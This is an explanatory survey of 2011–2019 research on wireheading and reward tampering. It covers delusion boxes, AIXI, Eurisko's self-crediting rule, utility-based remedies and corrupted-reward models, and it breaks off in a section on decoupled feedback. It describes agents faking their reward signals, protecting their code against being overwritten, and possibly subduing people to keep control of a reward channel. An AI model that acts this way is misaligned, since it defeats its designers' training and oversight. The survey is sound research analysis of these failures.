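# Academic research on wireheading, delusion boxes and reward tampering, 2011 to 2019

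## Reward signals and wireheading before 2011

In artificial intelligence, wireheading means obtaining reward by acting on the reward mechanism itself instead of doing the task. Between 2011 and 2019, a small group of researchers asked whether a capable machine trained by reward would do this, and how to design one that would not. They worked mostly with mathematical models of agents far more capable than any machine of the time. They built on the theory of learning from reward, a famous experiment on rats, a program from around 1980 that inflated one of its own ratings, and two informal arguments that seemed to contradict each other.

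### Rewards, states and utilities

A reinforcement learning (RL) agent chooses actions to maximise the total of a numerical reward signal. Its designers arrange for it to receive a reward after each action instead of specifying how to do the task, and the agent learns to take highly rewarded actions more often. Its behaviour therefore depends on what they reward. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a robot whose designers want it to explore, so they reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The robot soon settles into turning in circles, which satisfies both conditions indefinitely.

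The observed reward is the number that reaches the agent, whatever produced it. The intended reward is the number the agent would receive if the signal measured what the agent's designers want. The circling robot's observed reward is high, but its intended reward is close to zero.

Researchers usually write an RL problem as a Markov decision process, which has four parts. The first two are a set of states S, the situations the world can be in, and a set of actions A. A transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. A reward rule R(s, a) gives the number that the agent receives for taking a in s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) draws an example with two states and two actions, where P is a table of eight probabilities and R is a table of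 four numbers.

In the textbook version of the problem, the reward rule is part of the definition, so nothing the agent does can alter it. In a physical machine, the reward comes from a circuit, a program or a person pressing a button, and the agent may be able to alter it because all of these are parts of the world it acts on. To describe an agent that interferes with its reward, a theorist has to include the condition of the reward mechanism in the state.

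A utility function is another way to give an agent a goal. It assigns a value to each state of the world or to each history of observations. A utility agent maximises a utility function over states of the world, not a signal it receives from outside. It estimates which state the world is in, or would be in after some action, and scores that state itself.

### The rats and Eurisko

The word "wireheading" goes back to neuroscience. In work published in 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in a reward area of rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that delivered a small shock there. According to Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, the rats pressed the lever without rest, crossed an electrified grid to reach it, and lost all interest in food, water, sleep and sex until they died early. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, finds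 the same pattern in human behavior. A counterfeiter makes money without producing the goods whose value money is supposed to measure, and a student who breaks into a school's computer gets the grade without learning the material.

Yampolskiy found only two cases in machines, both from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat began at Stanford in 1976. Eurisko searched for new ideas in fields such as set theory, circuit design and war games. It stored both its concepts and its heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided the search, as records with labelled slots, so heuristics could examine, modify and create other heuristics. Each record had a worth, a number between 0 and 1,000 that rose or fell with how useful the record had been.

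Yampolskiy quotes Lenat recalling that Eurisko sometimes shut itself off overnight. The program had altered its own rules of judgement until "making no errors at all" counted as much as making productive discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. The story is thinly sourced, and *EURISKO*, Lenat's long 1983 paper on the program and its results, does not include it.

Lenat describes a rule in Eurisko, labelled H59, that quickly reached a worth of 999. Eurisko's makers examined it with some excitement but could not see why it was so good. Closer monitoring showed that whenever a new conjecture appeared with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The journalist Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, wrote that the rule had in effect "learned how to cheat". This kind of behavior was hard to prevent because the rules had full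 access to Eurisko's code and could rewrite any safeguard written in it. Lenat settled for a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

In the overnight shutdowns, the standard of success itself had changed. H59 left the standard unchanged but falsified the records to which Eurisko applied it. Neither case involved a machine that planned to raise its score. Eurisko generated variants of rules and kept the ones that rated well, including H59. The episode is evidence that a search can find a flaw in its own scoring by chance when the things it varies can alter the score. It is much weaker evidence about what an agent that understood its situation would choose.

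### AIXI

Answering that last question requires a model of a very capable agent, and theorists had one in AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) starts from the fact that decision theory solves the problem of acting rationally in an uncertain world if the agent knows the true probabilities. AIXI doesn't need to know them. It considers every computable environment, meaning every program that could be generating what it observes. It discards the programs that its experience has contradicted and gives more weight to the shorter ones that remain. Then it takes the action with the highest expected total reward under that weighting.

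No computer can carry out AIXI's calculation, but theorists use it to ask what an agent would do without limits on learning and planning. AIXI has faults even as an ideal. Aslanides cites results showing that it explores too little to be optimal in the long run and that it can perform poorly with certain starting beliefs.

Ring and Orseau take from AIXI a scheme of three lines. Write h for the history so far, the sequence of observations and actions, and |h| for its length. Then ha is that history followed by a possible action a, and hao is the same with an observation o after it. At time t = |h| + 1 the agent takes the action with the highest value v:

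aₜ = argmaxₐ vₜ(ha)

The values come from two equations that call on each other:

vₜ(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · vₜ(hao)

vₜ(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + maxₐ vₜ(ha)

Here ρ(o | ha) is the probability the agent assigns to observing o next. The value of an action is an average over the observations that might follow. The value of a history is its utility u(h), a number from 0 to 1, plus the value of the best action then available. The horizon function w sets how much a step at time |h| counts for an agent deciding at time t. As the histories in the calculation grow longer, t stays fixed at the moment of decision, and the agent alternates between averaging over possible observations and picking the best action.

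To get an RL agent from this, Ring and Orseau let every observation contain a reward r between 0 and 1 along with other information, and set u(h) equal to the latest reward. They set w to 1 for steps up to a fixed number m ahead. AIXI also requires a specific ρ that weights each program consistent with the history by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one.

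These lines don't include the state of the world. The utility function takes the reward from the history, so a reward of 1 counts the same whether a satisfied user pressed the button or a weight is lying on it.

### Would the agent take over its reward?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued before 2011 that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and that its users could then no longer train it through that channel. Hutter was less sure. In his book on AIXI, he granted that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, or even hack into the reward feedback directly. But he thought AIXI would probably resist hacking the feedback, because doing so was unlikely to help it survive in the long term.

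Hutter's reply depends on how long the agent can expect to control a captured signal. Suppose that, in the recursion, an agent receives an average reward of 0.6 per step from honest work and looks 100 steps ahead, for a total of 60. Capturing a signal that gives 1 per step is the better plan if the agent expects the capture to last more than 60 steps. Capture is a worse plan if it soon ends in breakdown or shutdown, as Hutter supposed, but this gives an agent that could make its capture secure a reason to do so. Yampolskiy, citing Yudkowsky, lists among the dangers that a system might subdue or even kill people to keep unchallenged control of its reward channel.

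Aslanides later ran the experiment on a small grid, using a computable variant of AIXI. The agent plans six steps ahead as it searches for a square that dispenses reward. Another square lets it modify itself so that everything it perceives carries the maximum reward. The agent explores normally until that square is within six steps, then goes straight to it and does nothing useful afterwards. Because the agent headed for the square before ever visiting it, its model must already have predicted high reward there. The demonstration confirms that such an agent prefers to modify itself this way once it knows of the option, but does not show that it would discover the option unaided.

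A separate line of thought led to the opposite expectation. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, considers machines that can rewrite their own software. Such a machine judges the consequences of a proposed change by its current goals. If a book-loving agent is offered the chance to become a book-burning one, it will forecast a future of burnt books, score that future by its present love of books, and decline. Omohundro therefore expected nearly all such systems to protect their utility functions. He allowed three exceptions, most of them rather strange. A utility function might refer to its own stored value. A machine short of memory might delete parts of the function that it expects never to use. And an agent in a conflict might add a preference for costly retaliation and reveal it to its enemies to deter them.

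Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the 2000s, includes this reasoning as a rule. The machine may rewrite any part of its code, including the part that governs rewriting, but only after proving that the rewrite is better, according to its current utility function, than continuing without it.

Omohundro argued that whether a system wireheads depends on how one formulates its utility function. His example is a chess robot with an internal register that counts the games it has won. Suppose the robot has ten steps and can spend each one either playing a game, which it wins half the time, or adding one to the register. If its utility function is the size of the register, ten games are worth 5 on average and ten increments are worth 10, so it never plays chess. If its utility function is the number of games actually won, increments are worth nothing, so it plays.

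Each robot would refuse to swap its goal for the other's. The register robot foresees that it would start playing chess and that its register would reach only about 5. The robot that values wins foresees that it would stop playing and win nothing. Both protect their utility functions, as Omohundro argued such systems would, even though the register robot is a wirehead.

The two expectations were about different kinds of agent. Yudkowsky's was about an agent whose goal is the signal it receives, so it can capture the signal without changing its goal. Omohundro's was about a utility agent, which would refuse to increment the counter. Neither goal protection nor a proof requirement turns an RL agent into a utility agent. Ring and Orseau remark in a footnote that the Gödel machine would not prevent an agent from using their delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its observations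 before it receives them.

Omohundro's remedy was to state the utility function in terms of what one wants to happen in the world. This is hard because a robot learns of its wins only through its sensors and memory, and a false report of a win can look just like a true one. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, predicted that almost all systems would also protect their "utility measurement systems from corruption". This prediction makes sense for an agent that treats the measurement as evidence of something else, but an agent that values the measurement for itself will welcome corruption that raises it. Yampolskiy still judged wireheading an unsolved problem for self-improving machines above a certain capacity, although many people expected such machines to choose against it.

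### Five overlapping terms

Later authors used several terms for these problems and did not always agree on their meanings. "Wireheading" is the most loosely used. Yampolskiy defines it as triggering the reward system directly, then adds an indirect form in which the agent fools its senses and an unaltered reward function responds to the illusion. Some authors don't count fooling the senses as wireheading.

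"Reward hacking" need not involve the reward mechanism, and Eurisko also provides an example of this. Lenat used the program to design fleets for Traveller, a war game whose national tournament it won in 1981 and 1982. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 people aboard, so the first hit still left enough people to run the ship. The game's designers had not foreseen this trick, which involved no tampering with the rules or the score. Whether it counts as a fault depends on whose intentions are considered. Lenat wanted to win the tournament and was content, while the organisers changed the rules after the first victory.

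| Term | Usual meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wireheading | Obtaining reward by acting on the reward mechanism instead of doing the task; authors differ on whether deceiving the sensors counts | The chess robot increments its win register |
| Self-delusion | The agent replaces its own observations with false ones that score well | A cleaning robot covers its camera so that it sees no dirt |
| Reward corruption | The observed reward differs from the intended reward, whether or not the agent had any part in it | A faulty sensor reports a win after a lost game |
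| Reward hacking | The agent gets a high observed reward by a route its designers did not intend, often with the reward mechanism left intact | The exploring robot turns in circles |
| Reward tampering | The agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward, either the reward function or that function's inputs | A robot rewrites its scoring rule, or feeds the rule false records |

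## 2011 to 2014: the delusion box and the first proposed remedies

In 2011 Ring and Orseau modeled the problem of captured rewards mathematically, and most of the agents they considered deceived themselves. Over the next three years other researchers looked for designs that would avoid this, mainly by making the agent value something other than a signal.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide everything outside the agent into an inner environment and a delusion box. Every observation passes through the box on its way to the agent. Each action has two parts: one acts on the inner environment, and the other is a program d for the box to run. When the inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, the agent receives

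o = d(oᵉ)

At first d passes everything through unchanged. The agent does not initially know about the box, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to give the box a high enough probability for their arguments to hold. This is a substantial assumption, since AIXI can stop exploring too early.

They compare four agents that choose actions by the same recursive scheme and differ only in their utility and horizon functions.

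| Agent | Utility of a history | Steps that count | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | The next m steps, equally | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations show the goal reached, otherwise 0 | Each step counts half as much as the one before | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicts its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally | Yes |
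| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the probability that the agent's starting beliefs gave to the history | Only the step m ahead | Not consistently |

For the RL agent, let P be its probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Programming the box to report a reward of 1 is worth at least P per step, because the plan pays 1 whenever there is a box. Leaving it alone pays r̄ if there is a box and at most 1 if there is none, which comes to at most

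P · r̄ + (1 − P) = 1 − P(1 − r̄)

The agent will therefore certainly use the box once P > 1 − P(1 − r̄), which rearranges to

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that expects 0.5 per step from honest work needs a probability above two thirds. An agent that expects 0.9 needs a probability above about 0.91, because it has less to gain.

These thresholds are sufficient but not necessary. They compare the worst case for the box, in which reaching for a box that isn't there earns nothing, with the best case for honest work. If the agent loses no reward in a failed attempt and keeps earning r̄, any probability above zero is enough.

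The goal seeker uses the box to save time. Each step of delay halves the value of success. If three observations would satisfy its goal, but producing them without the box takes ten steps, the box is the better plan once its probability exceeds 2⁻⁷, or 1 in 128.

The prediction seeker comes to use the delusion box through its wrong predictions. Each one rules out at least half of what the agent still thought possible, so the agent needs about four errors to settle on a claim with a starting probability of 1/16 and about ten for one at 1/1,024. "There is a box" starts out more probable than a full description of the world because it is less specific. The agent therefore becomes convinced that the box exists while it is still making errors about the rest of the world, and then has the box produce a sequence it can predict.

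The knowledge-seeking agent's goal is to make observations that rule out possible environments. The agent controls what the delusion box shows it, so those observations rule out very little. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau gave the intuition that an agent can fake a reward but cannot learn anything new by arranging to see what it already knows.

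### When the environment can rewrite the agent

Nothing in the model so far could harm the agent. Ring and Orseau next placed the agent's code in the inner environment, which could then read and overwrite it. In a companion paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), they had let agents rewrite themselves in an environment that could only read their code. According to Yampolskiy's summary, pressure from that environment led goal seekers and knowledge seekers to modify themselves, but not a survival agent, which values only preserving its original code.

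When its code can be overwritten and it has access to a delusion box, the optimal RL agent behaves like the optimal survival agent. The argument uses a special case in which the agent's code can only be the original or a "simpleton" program that repeats one action and sets the box to output zero. The box can overwrite the reward while the agent still receives all other information about the world. An intact agent then gives itself a reward of 1 at every step, and a replaced one gets 0, so the total reward is the number of steps for which the code survives. Over 100 steps, a plan that keeps the code safe for 90 steps earns 90, which beats the 40 earned by a plan that does useful work, however good, but gets the agent overwritten after 40 steps.

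Hutter had hoped that concern for survival would keep AIXI from hacking its reward. Here the agent hacks its reward first, and its only remaining goal is then to survive.

Ring and Orseau think the result has a more general meaning. That is plausible, but the equivalence is exact only because damage is all or nothing. A partly altered program might still run the box and collect a reward of 1, and then reward would no longer track the survival of the original code. The result also concerns an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way, but they do not prove it.

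### Would a knowledge seeker be a good design?

A knowledge seeker also has to protect its code, but it does not turn into a pure survival agent, because staying intact is not enough to keep it learning. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad abilities.

Their support for this is thin. They present their results as "statements" and "arguments" more often than as theorems and proofs, and their statement that a knowledge seeker avoids constant use of the box covers a version that fully knows its environment. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, went further and proved that, for certain horizon functions, a version that has to learn its environment explores it optimally in the long run.

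A complete proof would not solve the larger problem that such an agent has no reason to do what people want. Orseau presents it as fully autonomous, needing no teacher, but this also means that a teacher cannot set it a task. It "behaves as designed" only in the sense that it seeks knowledge, the one goal its designers gave it. It would clean a kitchen only if cleaning were the most informative thing to do, and it would prefer a harmful experiment if that taught it more.

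A narrower problem is that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments, as Orseau acknowledged to Muehlhauser. In other environments, it may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever. He agreed that this could well be called self-delusion.

His later work answers this worry. In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter defined an agent that values information gain, the reduction in its uncertainty about which environment it is in. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) compares this measure with an older one, which scores an observation by its improbability, calculated as minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. Suppose an agent doesn't know which of two equally likely rooms lies behind a door, and a television nearby shows one of 1,024 equally likely patterns at each step.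 Under the older measure, opening the door scores 1 the first time only, while every look at the screen scores 10. Under information gain, the door still scores 1 but the screen scores 0, because the patterns are equally likely whichever room is there.

Orseau and colleagues proved that the new agent does not treat noise as information and that it avoids inescapable traps. The proof covers all computable environments with randomness. Within the theory, this solves the television problem, but the agent is still not designed to follow anyone's instructions.

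### Valuing the world instead of the signal

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard objected that knowledge seekers have very specialised utility functions, while designers need an approach that works for many kinds of task. He and Daniel Dewey each proposed such an approach.

Dewey's paper *Learning What to Value* (2011) describes an observation-utility maximiser. The agent's designers write a utility function U over its whole history of interaction with the world, and the agent picks the actions whose expected history scores best under its current U. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Dewey argues, as Omohundro had, that such an agent would not rewrite U. Dewey also argues that it would not tamper with its sensors, because evidence of the tampering would appear in its history and a properly designed U would discount whatever the sensors reported afterwards.

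Ring and Orseau's goal seeker also scores its history, but only the observations, so a faked success and a real one get the same score. Dewey's agent can take into account that it covered its own camera. The weakness of Dewey's approach is that U must be "properly designed", which requires the people who write it to account for every kind of tampering the agent might find.

Dewey's second design, the value learner, spares them from writing U at all. They supply a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for judging, from the history, how likely each one is to be right. The agent values a future history h at

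V(h) = Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that can deliver your sandwich to your home or your workplace. If the drone is 80% sure you want it at work, and a correct delivery is worth 1, flying to your workplace is worth 0.8. Asking you first ensures a correct delivery but lowers its value by 0.05, to 0.95, so the drone has a reason to find out what you want.

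But the formula weighs each future by the beliefs the drone would hold in that future. If its rule counts any message in your name as evidence, the drone could send itself one asking for home delivery, and then score nearly 1 for flying there. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when such manipulation is a problem for some types of agent and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Dewey's proposal requires designers to specify what counts as evidence about the right utility function, and if they specify it badly, the agent can choose its own goal.

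Hibbard's approach computes utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations. It then calculates utility from the state of the world according to that model. When the model q leaves the state uncertain, the agent averages over the possibilities:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

where z is a possible history of the model's internal states. Since the designers can't know in advance what the learned model will look like, they write the utility function as a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent looks for the part of its model that fits.

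One of Hibbard's two examples is a guessing game. A switch in the environment is randomly set to on or off every fourth step and keeps that position until the next draw. The agent observes the switch and scores 1 each time it correctly guesses the next position. It can also replace its observations with any it chooses. If it keeps observing the switch, it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. Permanently replacing its observations would make it lose track of the switch and lower its average to 0.5, so the agent does not do this.

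The second step matters because if the same agent scored a point whenever its guess matched what it saw, it could show itself its own guess and score a point every time.

The example also shows how limited the protection is. The agent needs to look only once after each draw, so it could delude itself for the other three steps and lose nothing. It avoids delusion only because it sometimes needs accurate information, and Hibbard notes that in a fully deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would not need even that. The designers are protected because the illusion never counts toward the agent's score.

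Hibbard gives examples but does not prove his point for a broad class of agents. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) later supported his central point that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the real state behind its observations. An agent does have that incentive under some other utility functions, including one that simply counts received reward.

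The approach also needs a good model. Hibbard (2013) replied in a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, that an agent with a bad model would fail in simpler ways first, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. That is fair for gross errors, but less reassuring about an agent that understands everything well except how its sensors relate to what it is supposed to care about.

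Hibbard also proved that his agent would not change its own utility function. The proof assumes that the discount rate is constant, that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain, and that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. Ring and Orseau had dropped the last assumption to get their survival result.

### Yampolskiy's survey

By 2014 Yampolskiy had listed many ways for a machine's reward to go wrong. A machine might convert ever more matter into memory to store a larger reward number. It might inflate the points for a single action until it did nothing but adjust its own weights. A machine meant to make people happy might alter them so that they are happy with the world as it is. The list also includes a problem that directly threatens Hibbard's design, which is that when an agent revises its basic picture of the world, a goal stated in terms of the old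 picture may no longer refer to anything.

Yampolskiy sorts the proposed remedies into nine classes and finds trouble with all of them.

| Remedy | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Hide, encrypt or hardwire the reward function | A superintelligent system could break the protection, use a third party or work on its designers |
| Reset the reward function after each edit | A series of temporary edits has the effect of a permanent one |
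| Give the agent a revulsion against editing it | Same weaknesses as hiding it |
| Make the agent indifferent to changes in its goal | Indirect actions and other agents can get around the indifference |
| Police the agent from outside | Rules that restrain people are unlikely to work well on machines |
| Let competition weed out agents that wirehead | A superintelligent system may have no competitors |
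| Have the agent learn its utility function | It may learn to value the wrong thing |
| Tie the utility function to the real world | Nobody has shown clearly how to do it |
| Rely on rational agents to decline | No agent can predict the results of changing itself perfectly |

The first four remedies protect the reward function from an agent that may want to change it. Yampolskiy thinks that hiding the function would probably work for machines below human ability, as it did for Eurisko, but would backfire with more capable ones. Outside policing and competition both need someone or something strong enough to restrain the agent. The learned and world-based utility functions come from Dewey and Hibbard, and Yampolskiy criticizes them more for being unfinished than for being wrong.

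Yampolskiy gives the most space to the view that rational agents will decline to wirehead, which he describes as a recent consensus. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* is a typical example. It argues that today's RL agents may hijack their rewards, but that an advanced AI is better modeled as having a utility function defined over states of affairs. In Yudkowsky's version, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill. Yampolskiy replies that Gandhi knows what the pill does, while a real agent would have to work out a pill's effects and might get them wrong.

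Yampolskiy's objection is a good one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) later concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. Yampolskiy's objection applies to the first condition, because he doubts that any real agent could anticipate enough of those consequences.

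He gives the example of an agent that judges the effects of changing its reward function with 99% accuracy. It would get one decision in 100 wrong, and since a superintelligent machine makes trillions of decisions per second, he argues, it would go astray almost at once. The arithmetic is right if the agent keeps making such changes and its errors are independent. In that case, the chance that it has made no errors falls to one half after 69 changes and to about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000.

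Neither condition is likely to hold. An agent that makes trillions of decisions per second need not change its goals each time, and a cautious agent could refuse nearly every proposed change. It would wrongly refuse some improvements, but its goals would stay intact. Its errors are also unlikely to be independent, because they all come from the same model of the world. If there is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw that spoils every judgement, and it otherwise makes no errors, a million changes carry the same 1% risk as one. If errors were independent, the agent could check each change several times. Three separate checks that each miss 1% of bad changes would together let through one in a million.

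So the estimate does not show that failure would be rapid, but the risk behind it is still real because such a mistake can be permanent. Once an agent accepts a bad change to its utility function, it judges every later repair by the damaged version. Refusing changes lowers that risk but also gives up much of the benefit of self-improvement, and Yampolskiy was worried specifically about self-improving machines.

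## 2016 to 2018: learning goals from a reward signal that may be corrupted

Dewey's value learner needs a rule for judging which utility function is right, which Dewey left to designers. In 2016, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, of the Australian National University, proposed a reward-based rule in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. People reward the agent as they would any RL agent, but the agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to maximise that function. Everitt and Hutter wanted an agent that was as easy to control as an RL agent but, like a utility agent, gained nothing by faking its reward signal.

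### Two beliefs about reward

The model covers a single action, the state it leads to and one reward. The state s includes the condition of the agent's sensors. Someone who knows the true utility function u* looks at the state and gives the intended reward, u*(s). The sensors may distort this number on its way to the agent, which observes

r = d_s(u*(s))

where d_s is the distortion in state s. In an undeluded state, d_s leaves the reward unchanged.

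The agent has two sets of beliefs. Belief B is about what will happen. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r in s. Belief C is about utility functions, starting from a prior C(u). C(r | s) is the total prior weight of the functions that assign r to s. If the sensors are stuck at 1 in s, then B(1 | s) is 1, but C(1 | s) is the prior weight of the functions that assign 1 to s.

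After observing r in s, the agent discards every utility function that gives s some other value and rescales the weights of the rest. The value of an action is then

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

summed over states, rewards and utility functions. This looks different from what an RL agent maximises, but it comes to the same thing. Every function that survives the observation gives s the value r, so their average is r whatever their weights. The sum reduces to

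V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r

which is the expected observed reward. Without some further restriction, the value learner is an RL agent and has the same reason to wirehead.

The paper illustrates this by considering two utility functions for a chess agent that can bring about a neutral position or a loss and can also set its sensors to any value.

| Utility function | Neutral | Loss | Prior |
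|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (the true one) | 0 | −1 | 2/3 |
| u₂ | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensors to report 1, it becomes certain of u₂, because only u₂ gives a loss the value 1. It then values the loss at 1, while the neutral position is worth 0 under both functions. The unconstrained agent therefore prefers to lose with a faked reward. It manipulates its evidence to favour the less likely function because that function is easier to satisfy.

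### The constraint

The remedy is to allow only actions on which the two beliefs agree. The agent may take action a only if, for every reward r and every state s that a might lead to,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

The faked win fails this test because B(1 | loss) is 1, while C(1 | loss) is 1/3. Undeluded actions pass because the paper assumes that B and C agree when the sensors are accurate.

The proof that this removes the incentive takes two steps. Under the constraint, C(r | s) can replace B(r | s) in the average of the agent's later beliefs about any utility function u:

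Σᵣ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = Σᵣ C(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = C(u)

The last equality is the ordinary rule that beliefs averaged over all the evidence one expects to see come back to the prior. Putting C(u) into the value formula gives

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The result no longer depends on the observed reward and is simply the expected utility under the prior. In the chess example, an undeluded loss has an expected utility of 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3 and an undeluded neutral position has an expected utility of 0, so the constrained agent avoids losing.

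The agent can still learn from the reward it eventually sees. The paper compares this to looking in a fridge, where your opinion about whether there is milk should change when you see milk, not when you decide to look. The constraint rules out the equivalent of holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

The paper also claims that two distortions satisfy the constraint in the chess example: sensors stuck at 0 and sensors that swap 1 with −1. This is true in the neutral position, where the reward is 0 anyway, but in the loss both distortions violate the paper's own definition. Sensors stuck at 0 make B(0 | loss) equal to 1, while C(0 | loss) is 0 because neither utility function gives a loss the value 0. With the swap, B(1 | loss) is 2/3 and C(1 | loss) is 1/3. The error does not undermine the main result, since the constraint excludes more faking than the paper claims.

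A harmful distortion can still be allowed. If u₁ and u₂ had equal priors, swapping the signs would leave both probabilities at one half. An agent that lost would then read a true −1 as a 1 and conclude that losing is good. The theorem shows that the agent has nothing to gain from such a swap, but not that it will never make one.

An agent that maximised expected utility under C(u) directly would learn nothing if C(u) never changed. If it updated C(u) after every reward, its goal would change slightly at each step, and by Omohundro's argument about goal protection it would try to stop its later selves from learning. The constrained agent values the future by the beliefs it will have then, which is meant to avoid this conflict.

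### How far the result reaches

A small experiment accompanied the proof. Its 20 states combined five situations with four sensor settings: honest, sign-reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. There were seven reward levels, from −3 to 3, and ten candidate utility functions. The RL agent always went to a state with the sensors stuck at 3. The constrained agent first worked out C(u) from its predictions of reward in two states known to be undeluded. It needed at least two because each state supplies at most seven equations and there were ten unknown weights. Under most experimental settings, the constraint left only honest states. It usually excluded sign-reversed states because the prior was lopsided, which is consistent with the equal-priors case above.

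The experiment confirms the algebra but gives little evidence about whether anyone could build such an agent. The programmers constructed belief B from an exact description of what each sensor setting does to the reward. The paper acknowledges that designers who had such a description could probably have the agent maximise the intended reward directly, without the constraint.

The theorem has other limits. It covers one action and one reward, while the agents that concerned Ring and Orseau plan over many steps. It assumes that B and C agree exactly in undeluded states, and nobody knew how much a small mismatch would matter. It also assumes that the sensors are accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with them, so it doesn't cover broken sensors or tampering by outsiders. Finally, the pool of utility functions could include one that values the received reward itself. No observation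 would count against that function, since it matches whatever reward arrives, and if its prior weight were large enough, the agent would wirehead to satisfy it.

The 2016 paper on self-modification, which Everitt and Hutter wrote with Daniel Filan and Mayank Daswani, is a companion to this one and bears on Yampolskiy's doubts about rational agents. A small example shows why foresight matters when an agent can modify itself. Suppose an agent can earn 1 per step for ten steps, or accept an edit that earns it 2 on the first step but then makes it pursue something worthless by its present standard. An agent that foresees this change scores the edit at 2, less than the 10 it would earn otherwise, and refuses. An agent that assumes it will still follow its present plan afterwards scores the edit at 2 + 9 = 11 and accepts. Such foresight protects a bad goal as well as a good one, as with Omohundro's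 register robot.

### Rewards that are already corrupt

In value reinforcement learning the signal is honest until the agent spoils it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, dropped that assumption. Their model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, adds one element to the usual set of states, actions, transitions and rewards. This is a corruption function K, which turns the intended reward of each state into the observed one:

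R_obs(s) = K_s(R_int(s))

The agent sees only R_obs but is scored on the total of R_int. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In this case, K_s turns every reward into 1 in the shower and leaves rewards unchanged elsewhere. The same notation covers badly written reward functions, such as the one in a boat-racing game where an agent earned points by circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets while losing every race. Wireheading is therefore one of several causes of corruption, many of which don't require a highly intelligent agent.

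Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, the amount of intended reward an agent misses compared with an agent that knows the true situation. They first prove that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any agent is at least half that of the worst agent possible. This is because every world has a mirror world in which each intended reward x becomes 1 − x and the corruption function cancels the change, so the agent observes the same thing in both. For example, a robot might observe a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 when baking a cake, where these rewards are correct in one world and reversed in the other. If it spends a share p of its time in the shower, it earns p per step in the first world and 1 − p in the second, so in the worse of the two it earns at most half of what was available.

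That result is unsurprising, since the observed reward carries no information in such a setting. The next result is more damaging because it holds even under assumptions that favour the agent. Designers guarantee that some states are free of corruption, and only a few others are corrupt. The agent can reach every state and stay there, and high rewards are common. Everitt and colleagues compare an agent that maximises observed reward with a Bayesian agent that accounts for possible corruption and maximises its best estimate of intended reward. In some environments that meet these assumptions, both agents have a long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, the regret is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

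The Bayesian agent fails because it learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so nothing it observes elsewhere can contradict a high reward observed in a corrupt state. After exploring, it settles on the observed reward it considers the best sign of a high intended reward, but the state with that observed reward may be corrupt. This problem also applies to value reinforcement learning, whose central idea was to use reward as evidence. Doing so can remove the motive to fake a reward, but an agent with misleading evidence and no way to check it will still pursue the wrong thing.

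### Checking one source against another

One way to handle corrupted rewards is to let the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. In their version, an agent in state s receives a report on the reward of a randomly chosen state s′, and the report can be false only if s is corrupt.

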